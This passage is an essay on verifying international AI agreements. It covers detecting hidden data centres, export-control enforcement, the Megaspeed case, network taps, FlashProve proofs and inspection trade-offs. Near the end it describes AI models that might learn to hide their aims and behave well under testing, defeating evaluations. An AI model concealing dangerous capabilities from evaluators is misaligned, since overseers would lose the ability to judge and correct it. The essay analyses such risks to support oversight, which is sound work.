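Because of those missing chips, somebody also has to look for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues, who focus on projects using thousands of chips for several months, propose six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

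Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six main layers, and a less robust one. Satellites are good at spotting a big construction site with rows of cooling units and a new power line, but much less useful for finding chips in an existing warehouse, or in one hall of a data centre that otherwise stores people's photographs. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they do not want a regime to depend on it.

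A data center's electricity use is harder to disguise than its building, because almost all the power its chips draw turns into heat that the owner has to remove. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip given earlier, 50,000 H100s need about 65 megawatts before cooling, which should stand out in a grid operator's records. But 10,000 H100s need only 13 megawatts, which many factories also use, and a state that controls its own grid can withhold the records.

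Suppliers' records are probably more useful. A hidden project has to buy chips, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems, and each purchase leaves a record with a supplier that may not be helping to hide the project. Investigators can compare what suppliers sold with what the registry lists, though this works badly for chips bought before anyone was keeping count.

Whistleblower programmes could help almost immediately. Baker and colleagues describe them as simple, precedented and ready to implement, though their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Interviews have similar strengths but fail if staff lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into computers without the target's permission. But other countries may find it hard to check the agencies' claims, so a government that accuses a rival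 on the basis of a secret source may convince only its allies.

Baker and colleagues say that each of the six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. This seems optimistic for the three human layers, since they describe the effectiveness of each as unclear in their own comparison. The case for combining several imperfect layers is much stronger.

For example, suppose that four independent channels have yearly chances of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% (invented numbers) of exposing a particular hidden site. The chance that all four miss it in a year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31%, so together they have about a 69% chance of finding it, compared with 30% for the best single channel.

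Independence is doing a lot of work in this calculation. A government that is good at keeping engineers quiet is probably also good at hiding purchases. Suppose instead that half of all hidden sites are careless, with detection chances of 50%, 50%, 35% and 35%, and half are well hidden, with chances of 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The averages are the same as before, but the combined result is worse, and the difference matters more as time passes:

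| Time in operation | All sites equally well hidden | Half careless, half well hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | 58% |
| 3 years | 97% | 80% |
| 8 years | more than 99.9% | 96% |

The monitoring body finds nearly all the carelessly hidden sites within the first year or two, leaving the half that are well hidden. By then it may have found many sites and still be missing the project that worries it most.

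In the second illustration, a hidden site with 10,000 chips, running at the speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, would take about eight years to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly three times the size of this year's largest. Even under the less favourable assumptions in the table, the site would have only a 4% chance of finishing undetected.

Unfortunately, the eight-year figure assumes today's methods. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, the operator could wait two years and then finish in just under eleven months, for a total of less than three years. Its chance of escaping detection would rise from 4% to about 20%. So hiding from a good monitoring regime is slow, and the delay is very valuable, but the regime can't treat 10,000 missing chips as harmless.

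### Training spread over many sites

During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, so developers like to put them in one building with very fast connections. Distributed training uses chips at separate sites to train the same model, typically by having the sites exchange less data or exchange it less often. Scher and Thiergart expect further advances to make this practical, and give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part in a large run. They think developers would continue to prefer a few huge data centres if no agreement limited AI, but an agreement would give anyone violating it good reason to spread their chips across more sites.

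A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws 130 megawatts for the chips alone, before cooling. If the chips are split evenly among 20 sites, each site draws 6.5 megawatts, and the chips are much harder to find from satellite images or electricity use. Inspectors also have to visit more places, because they can no longer ignore medium-sized data centres.

But the project still needs 100,000 chips, and perhaps more if slow connections leave some of them idle. Records from factories and sellers therefore remain just as useful, which is one of Scher and Thiergart's main reasons for tracking chips instead of buildings. Human sources may even become more useful, since 20 sites need more technicians, guards and electricians than one, and each of them is a possible whistleblower. However, someone who works at a small site may not know that it is part of a larger project. The traffic between sites also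 gives intelligence agencies something to look for that a single building would not produce, although a state with its own cables could make it hard to intercept.

Some of the sites might not be hidden. An owner could declare every chip truthfully and lie only about what the chips were computing. Counting chips would not expose that violation, so detecting it would require checks on the workload.

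### What export controls have shown

Nobody has tried a worldwide registry, but the United States has spent several years trying to keep its most advanced AI chips away from Chinese companies. This is the best available test of how well a government can control where chips go when rich buyers want them elsewhere. Enforcing these controls is harder than enforcing a registry in one respect, because the American government has no general right to inspect data centres abroad. The controls are also one country's policy, enforced against a rival that never agreed to them.

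The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. It reportedly rented much of this equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba. American authorities have been investigating whether it also diverted chips to China.

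According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, reported in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the inquiry began in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list the following month. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which bars a company from buying American technology without a licence, until 23 November 2026. That was about two weeks after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive put the company in the news, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

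The department listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. Its filing, quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, cites a "significant risk" of their involvement in diverting chips. That judgement falls well short of proof that smuggling took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department has not charged it. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit is also on the list, denies having diverted restricted chips.

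Despite a long investigation, there is still no public finding on where all of Megaspeed's chips went. A registry with inspections could have answered that in weeks by comparing Nvidia's sales with the machines in Megaspeed's data centres. But locating the chips may have been only part of the difficulty. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and that the listing then stalled for months. A monitoring body that depended on a government with a large commercial interest in chip sales could face the same problem.

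Rhodium's analysis also compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including capacity abroad. In its scenario of strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2027 rises from 6 times to 12 times. If American capacity stayed the same, that would mean roughly halving the computing power available to Chinese firms. The scenario combines an end to smuggling with limits on renting and the withdrawal of licences for legal sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, so it doesn't measure the effect of smuggling alone. Still, smuggling and legal access together seem far too large to ignore.

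By 2030, the estimated advantage under strict enforcement ranges from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China makes for itself. Export controls can do little about those chips. A worldwide registry would have to cover Chinese factories, which would require China's agreement.

### Rented chips and customer checks

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre anywhere in the world. American regulators call this remote access. The chips stay where the registry lists them, so even a perfect record of their locations would show nothing unusual.

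For years, American rules left Chinese companies able to rent computing power abroad. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, banned sending advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China. It did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and how data centres there served Chinese customers who could no longer buy the chips themselves.

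BIS's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A licence is also required if a data centre later begins serving such a customer with chips it already has, and data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

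Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed for the hidden site, 750 chips perform a little under 10^25 FLOP in a year. This is close to the European Union's threshold for a single model, which makes the rule fairly strict for one about access to computing power.

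To apply it, a cloud provider must run checks similar to the "know your customer" checks at banks. It must find out who is renting the chips and who owns or controls that company, directly or indirectly. If the customer is an intermediary, the provider must also find out who will ultimately use the computing power. It has to add up the capacity the customer can reach across data centres that share resources or work, so that the customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a job among linked buildings. The exporter has to keep records of the data centre's checks. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

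Licensing conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require similar checks for some chips sold to China itself. The final recipient must screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

Customer checks have weaknesses. Ownership can be hard to trace through a series of companies, and the provider loses business if it finds a reason to refuse. Each provider also sees only its own customers' activity, so if a developer rents from several unconnected companies, only a body that collects all their records can see the total. Malaysia may be moving towards a partial solution. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. That would be something like a national registry, and inspectors could compare the two figures.

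The new American rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered such services all along, but a court might disagree.

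The rule's bigger limitation for global monitoring is that it is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, so it applies based on where a customer has its headquarters. A regime for controlling dangerous AI would need the same records of ownership and capacity for every customer, including American companies, and would then have to find out what those customers were doing with the chips.

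## Checking what declared chips are used for

Suppose a company registers a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and says they are all answering customers' questions. An inspector can't verify this by counting the chips, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Better evidence has to come from inside the machines, or at least from the cables and power lines that serve them. But the machines hold the model's weights, the company's training methods and its customers' conversations, and the inspector may work for a rival government.

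An inspector might need to check many different kinds of claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, gives some examples: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model a company uses for its own AI research is one that passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors must also account for the rest of the site's computing time. Otherwise a company could prove its claims about every job it listed and still do something forbidden with the chips it left off the list.

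### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google DeepMind. It was meant for rules about large training runs, and it works roughly like this:

1. Every so often, each chip logs a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing the file changes the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the file.
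2. The owner keeps a record of each training run: the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors later read the logs from a random sample of chips.
4. For each hash they pick, the owner has to produce the matching weights and the record of the run that led to them.
5. The inspectors repeat a few short stretches of that run. They start from one saved copy of the weights and check that they arrive at the next.
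6. If the record holds up, they can calculate how much compute the run used and compare it with the limit.

An owner who wants to disguise a forbidden run has to invent a false training history for its weights, and inspectors might repeat any part of that history. They need to check only a small sample, as with counting chips. If 5% of the logged snapshots come from a forbidden run, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them.

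The scheme works only if the owner can't alter the chip's software. It also reveals little about inference, which leaves the weights unchanged, so a snapshot would show which model a chip was holding but not what anyone used it for. And whoever repeats the training has to handle the weights and the data. Scher and Thiergart, who cite Shavit's work, would therefore repeat it in a data centre that every party trusts, which they admit is "a tall order".

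Most later proposals keep Shavit's basic idea that the owner commits to a record and inspectors then check random parts of it. They differ mainly in who keeps the record and how anyone can check it without reading it.

### Recording what the chips do

The chip itself is the natural place to record how it is used. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which shields a running program from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement identifying the program. Anthropic has published an early research sketch of how it might use such features to prove that users' data stays private, so there is some commercial reason to develop them. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

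But inspectors can trust a chip's report only if they trust the chip, and American and Chinese inspectors would each have to trust the other country's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly give up on making complex chips that rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, a change that adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

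Cankaya would put the recorder in the cables instead. The owner divides its inference chips into units of perhaps a few hundred, and every cable leaving a unit passes through a network tap, which copies the traffic. The tap has fixed circuits and ideally no software, so there is very little to hack. It hashes all the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the owner stores the traffic. Taps are common in other industries. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network.

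The owner has good reason to distrust a foreign tap, because it could send out secrets along with the hashes. In Cankaya's design, an optical splitter gives the owner an identical copy of everything the tap sends, and the owner recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. A relay under the owner's control then re-sends the message on its own schedule, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light signal. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that the relay hasn't changed the message. The simplest splitters are fused strands of glass, so both sides can examine them under a microscope.

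The design should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. These are Cankaya's requirements, not measurements. His cost estimate depends on what the traffic in and out of an AI data centre consists of, which he doesn't yet know. Training is harder to monitor than inference, because chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. To monitor it, inspectors would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps fast enough for its internal links.

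### Power, memory and bandwidth

Physical measurements can help with the chips that are missing from the owner's list. Power meters show roughly how hard the site has been working, and inspectors can subtract the jobs they have verified:

unexplained computing = total computing at the site − verified computing.

Even a small share of unexplained computation can matter. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, the other 5% is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European Union's threshold for a single model.

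The owner can also try to enlarge the remainder unnoticed by declaring a wasteful version of a permitted job, running an efficient version, and using the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want better ways to estimate how efficiently a given job could run, which they list as an unsolved research problem. Identifying a job from its power use alone is harder still. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult when the owner is a state trying to cheat, though temporary access to the code would help because inspectors could then see how honest jobs use power.

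Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory by filling all of it with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces back. An owner who had kept a hidden model there would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take measurably longer. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 billionths of a second, according to Cankaya, while fetching data from another server takes one or two millionths. Wiping the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and their solid-state drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet demonstrated the timing test between two servers using a probe elsewhere on the network.

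Scher and Thiergart particularly like the cruder method of restricting what the chips can do, so that there is less to check. Inspectors would let, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The connection would be fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a big training run. Suppose it carries one megabyte per second, and the 128 chips write 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second. At four bytes each, the tokens need only 0.4 megabytes per second. One full update for a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 800 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send.

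Bandwidth limits require minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site, but no access to the owner's code. They wouldn't stop a group of 128 chips from training a small model on its own, and better methods for compressing updates would make the limits less effective. Still, they would make it very hard to secretly turn a large inference site into a large training site.

### Checking the record without reading it

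Once a record exists, somebody has to compare it with what the owner says happened. In Cankaya's main plan, the comparison runs inside the owner's facility, on at least three small clusters with no connection to the outside. The owner, the inspecting side and a third party each trust a different cluster.

The inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner feeds in the matching traffic and a description of the job. Each cluster repeats the job and screens the result for violations. Fast AI chips do the heavy calculation, but they don't receive the owner's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat it. A very simple computer compares the two results. If all the clusters agree, they release a minimal verdict that both sides see at the same time.

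An owner who can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the data match but the repeated job gives a different result, the owner may have lied or something may have malfunctioned, and the inspectors have to investigate. If the clusters give different results from one another, nothing leaves the room until someone finds the cause.

AI chips don't always give exactly the same answer twice, which is a problem for inspectors who need to compare results. The chips round numbers off, and the rounding can depend on the order of the additions and on which other requests a chip is handling. Honest owners will sometimes fail if inspectors demand an exact match, but if inspectors allow small differences, a dishonest owner can hide some computing or information in them. Software can make chips repeat their results exactly, though one method slowed them by about 20%. Cankaya points to a system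 called Verde, which got identical results from several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations and calculating with more precise numbers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a similar workable scheme, with narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for the confidential calculations. A separate site might be easier to guard, but the owner's data would have to be sent there. Cankaya's version keeps the data on site but requires building a secure room in every facility.

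### FlashProve and cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a trusted room. In Lawfare's explanation, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs have long existed for simple calculations, but they were far too slow to be practical for large language models.

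In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights. For any later request, the provider can prove that the model with this fingerprint gave the reply, and a customer or inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 then handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference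 software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but hasn't published its code. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, and the company labels its results as alpha, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

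A proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the reply it checks, but inspectors wouldn't need one for every reply. Demanding a proof for one request in a thousand would add about 7% to 9.5% to the site's computing, and one in ten thousand would add less than 1%. Suppose a site answers a million requests a day and secretly uses a forbidden model for 1% of them. A thousand random checks would almost certainly find at least one of those requests. If the site used the forbidden model for only ten requests a day, a thousand checks that day would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

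However, FlashProve only covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks its next token by a fixed rule. Commercial services normally use a different kind of arithmetic and add some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with the usual arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. So a provider couldn't run its normal service and produce exact proofs for a few replies when an inspector asked. It would have to generate all its replies in the provable form, or accept a looser check that proves less.

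The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, far less than a long conversation, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use just part of the network for each token. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that how long a proof takes to produce might leak information about the weights. Its team wrote formal mathematical proofs of the protocol's security, but doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. Ticong adds that the public code is unmaintained and that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to build it into its commercial services.

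A valid proof shows that a certain model answered a certain prompt. The biggest gap for a monitoring body is that the proof doesn't show whether the model is safe, how it was trained, or what other chips at the site were doing at the time. Inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the site's computing.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that no technical means of verifying training exists, so rules on training compute rely on developers' own reports. They add that recent studies of AI governance describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but not yet practical for the largest models.

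### Inspectors and staff

People can provide information that hashes and power meters can't. An engineer usually knows what a training run is for, and an inspector with access to the code can ask why it contains a certain step. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists human audits and whistleblower protection, along with software and hardware methods, as ways to verify what developers do.

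| Method | What it can establish | What inspectors have to trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the chip | Which program and model it ran | The chip's design, maker and secret key | Owners may have to replace insecure chips | Basic versions on sale, but weak against a determined state |
| Network taps | What traffic left a group of chips | The wiring, the guards and a secure place to check samples | Target below 10% of the hardware, ideally 1% | Pilot |
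| Power and memory checks | How much computing or memory is unexplained | The sensors and estimates of efficiency | No reliable figure | Research |
| Re-running samples | That a declared job gives the recorded result | Their own checking machine | Small clusters at each site | Pilot |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a model with a known fingerprint gave a reply | The mathematics and the checking software | 70 to 95 times normal GPU time per proved request | Prototype for inference, none for training |
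| Inspectors and staff | What the work is for | The honesty and freedom of the people they ask | Access to sites, code and staff | Available now |

### How the six layers support one another

Baker and colleagues propose six layers so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose an owner secretly trains a model on a tenth of its declared chips and has found a way to falsify the chips' own logs. The taps would still record traffic that no declared job explains, unless the training stayed inside one monitored unit. In that case, the power meters would show more work than the declared jobs require, unless the owner had exaggerated those jobs in advance. The engineers running the secret project would also know about it. To avoid detection, the owner would have to keep the logs, traffic, power readings and engineers' accounts consistent for months.

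The six layers are not fully independent, though. The taps and the sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, and both sit in the owner's building, so one flawed cluster or one bribed team of guards could undermine both. A government that can frighten potential whistleblowers can probably also tell its engineers what to say in interviews. In a country with little press freedom, inspectors should perhaps count the six layers as only three or four independent ones.

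The layers don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography, in which cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If a state would lose five times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, a detection chance of just over 20% would be enough to deter it. Deterrence works well for ordinary violations but badly if a government believes that being first to a vastly superior AI would make it too powerful to punish, because it would then expect an enormous gain and little loss from getting caught.

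False alarms could also wreck an agreement. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million failed its check because of a software bug or a flipped bit, inspectors would have several alarms to investigate every day. The agreement would collapse if they treated every alarm as cheating, but cheaters would have an excuse if inspectors dismissed them all as bugs. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how an investigation escalates, but doesn't specify the procedure.

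### From drawings to racks

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, describes the small group of engineers working on this technology. One of the firms involved, Amodo, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's recorded output with a repeated run despite small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wipes.

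Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. The field probably needs this kind of testing most, since nearly all the designs above look sound in theory but few have faced a serious attacker. Amodo and Lucid have a professional interest in verification being possible.

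The field is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and sensors. Amodo reports that in July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. But a rack holds dozens of chips at most, while a frontier data centre has 100,000 or more. The data centre's owner may also want the monitoring equipment to fail.

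### Work that looks alike

Some distinctions an agreement might need are hard to draw even with perfect equipment. Training and inference used to be fairly easy to tell apart, because training required constant heavy traffic between chips and inference didn't. Reinforcement learning has made this harder. The model spends much of its time generating answers, which is ordinary inference, and the developer then uses the better answers to adjust the weights. A site that only generates answers could be serving customers, or it could be doing most of the computation for a training run whose weights are updated somewhere else. Bandwidth limits would help a little, because the updated weights have to be sent back to the chips that generate the answers.

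Telling permitted research from forbidden research is harder. Suppose an agreement allows experiments to make models safer but bans experiments to make them more capable. In both kinds, researchers train small models, change something and measure the result. An experiment that makes a model better at following instructions could count as either. Inspectors could re-run the job to confirm exactly what the researchers did and still disagree about its purpose.

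Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign. The hashes, weights and power use would all pass inspection, so a person or an AI has to read the text. He suggests AI agents could do this inside the sealed room, using software that both sides have approved. Owners would keep the old records so that inspectors could search them again later with better software, and a cheater would have to guess what that software might detect. If the AI agents' own reliability is uncertain, however, some of the original problem returns.

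Baker and colleagues caution more generally that a rule might fail to prevent the danger it was written for even if inspectors verify beyond doubt that it was followed. Such a rule might cap the compute a model uses or its score on a test. Simple rules are easier to verify, but also easier to satisfy while doing something dangerous.

### Three inspections or seven

Closer inspection reveals more of what the chips' owner has good reason to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem often prevents arms control agreements. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other side's weaknesses, and limiting it to avoid that may leave it too weak to reassure anyone.

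A well-known example is the 1963 negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air fairly well, but they couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They had reduced their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered up to three and suspected that more would be a cover for spying. The two sides never agreed on the number, or on how a visit would work. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

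The conflict is sharper for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because an AI inspector might leave with a copy of the model's weights, while a nuclear inspector can't take a warhead home. Even very small leaks can matter. In Cankaya's design, a malicious inspector's machine could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault. At one fault a day, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 days, and that key might decrypt a lot of data. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

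The most hopeful reply is that modern cryptography can give inspectors assurance while exposing less of what a country wants to keep secret. Khrushchev couldn't let an American visit a site and learn only whether a nuclear test had taken place there. A sealed cluster or a zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, come close to this for AI by releasing only a yes or a no. The reply seems right for well-defined claims, such as which model is running, but it is less convincing for judgements about the purpose of research, because inspectors would keep wanting to ask more questions.

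Negotiators could also choose rules that need less inspection, as they did in 1963. Checking a limit on the connections between chips would expose far less information than checking a rule about what researchers may study. But such a limit would forbid some harmless work and permit some dangerous work, just as the 1963 treaty allowed underground nuclear tests to continue. The Plan A deal in *AI 2040* instead makes much of the information about AI development open to the other side by default, leaving fewer secrets to protect. Companies whose value depends on keeping that information secret would presumably resist.

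Rivals can also grow to accept closer inspection. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Such access had been unthinkable in 1963. But that change took 25 years, and AI developers are unlikely to have that long.

### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. They also say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. Governments that started now would have to rely on the remaining methods, which are simple, intrusive or expensive.

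The simplest option is to switch the chips off. Inspectors would disconnect the power, seal the racks, install cameras and come back at random. With no workload running, there is nothing to classify and there are no secrets to expose, and a power meter is enough to show that the chips are still idle. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would allow them to be turned back on. David says he isn't an expert and recommends Tom Milton's October 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours over his own post, but his conclusion follows fairly directly from the state of the prototypes.

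Shutting down a site would be very expensive. If an H100 rents for, say, $2 an hour, a site with 100,000 of them would lose about $1.75 billion worth of computing a year, and its customers would lose whatever they were using it for. A government could instead let the site keep serving customers but limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. Most of the site's inference business could continue, but large training runs would become impractical there.

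Governments could combine this with resident inspectors, staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, none of which needs new technology. Letting foreign experts read the code under supervision would make the checks much stronger, but it would also reveal to them the owner's secrets that the unfinished technology is meant to protect.

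## Judging a project dangerous and stopping it

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a company is training a new model on 100,000 chips, with the code and data it declared. Somebody still has to decide whether to let the run continue, and no government has a reliable test for whether the model will be dangerous.

In mid-2026, the American government withdrew public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, according to *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to go only to a small group of American companies, at the government's request. The essay argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval, so the government would refuse every request. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that the government did let Anthropic release Fable again after the company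 promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism. That promise still doesn't establish what other developers must show to get approval.

### What could serve as a test

The most direct test is a capability evaluation. In a closed environment, testers ask the model to do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, and see how far it gets. Success is strong evidence of danger, but failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or, as Karnofsky warns, training may have taught it to hide its aims.

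Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, has the same worry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says concealment would deprive developers of the quick feedback that lets engineers find and fix most faults.

Concealment can make a clean test result much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the systems inspectors examine are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those and never flags a safe one. A clean result then lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. But if training has taught the dangerous systems to behave well under test, so that the test catches only 10% of them, an identical clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

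A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. A regulator then accepts or rejects the argument. This process is weak because the developer knows far more than the regulator and wants its case accepted. Plan A would make frontier research public, partly so that rival companies can challenge weak safety cases. Kokotajlo compares this to a court in which each side has a lawyer.

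A safety case can also become outdated if the model changes after approval. In one episode of the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning after deployment. Existing safety cases depend on studying a model before deployment, and a model that gained new abilities afterwards would no longer be the one the regulator had approved.

Inspectors can check a project's security more easily than its model's aims. They can find out who can copy the weights, whether the model can reach the internet, and how long a hired team of hackers takes to break in. Poor security is a good reason to stop a project, since a thief could run the model without the developer's precautions. But a developer with good security might still deploy a dangerous model.

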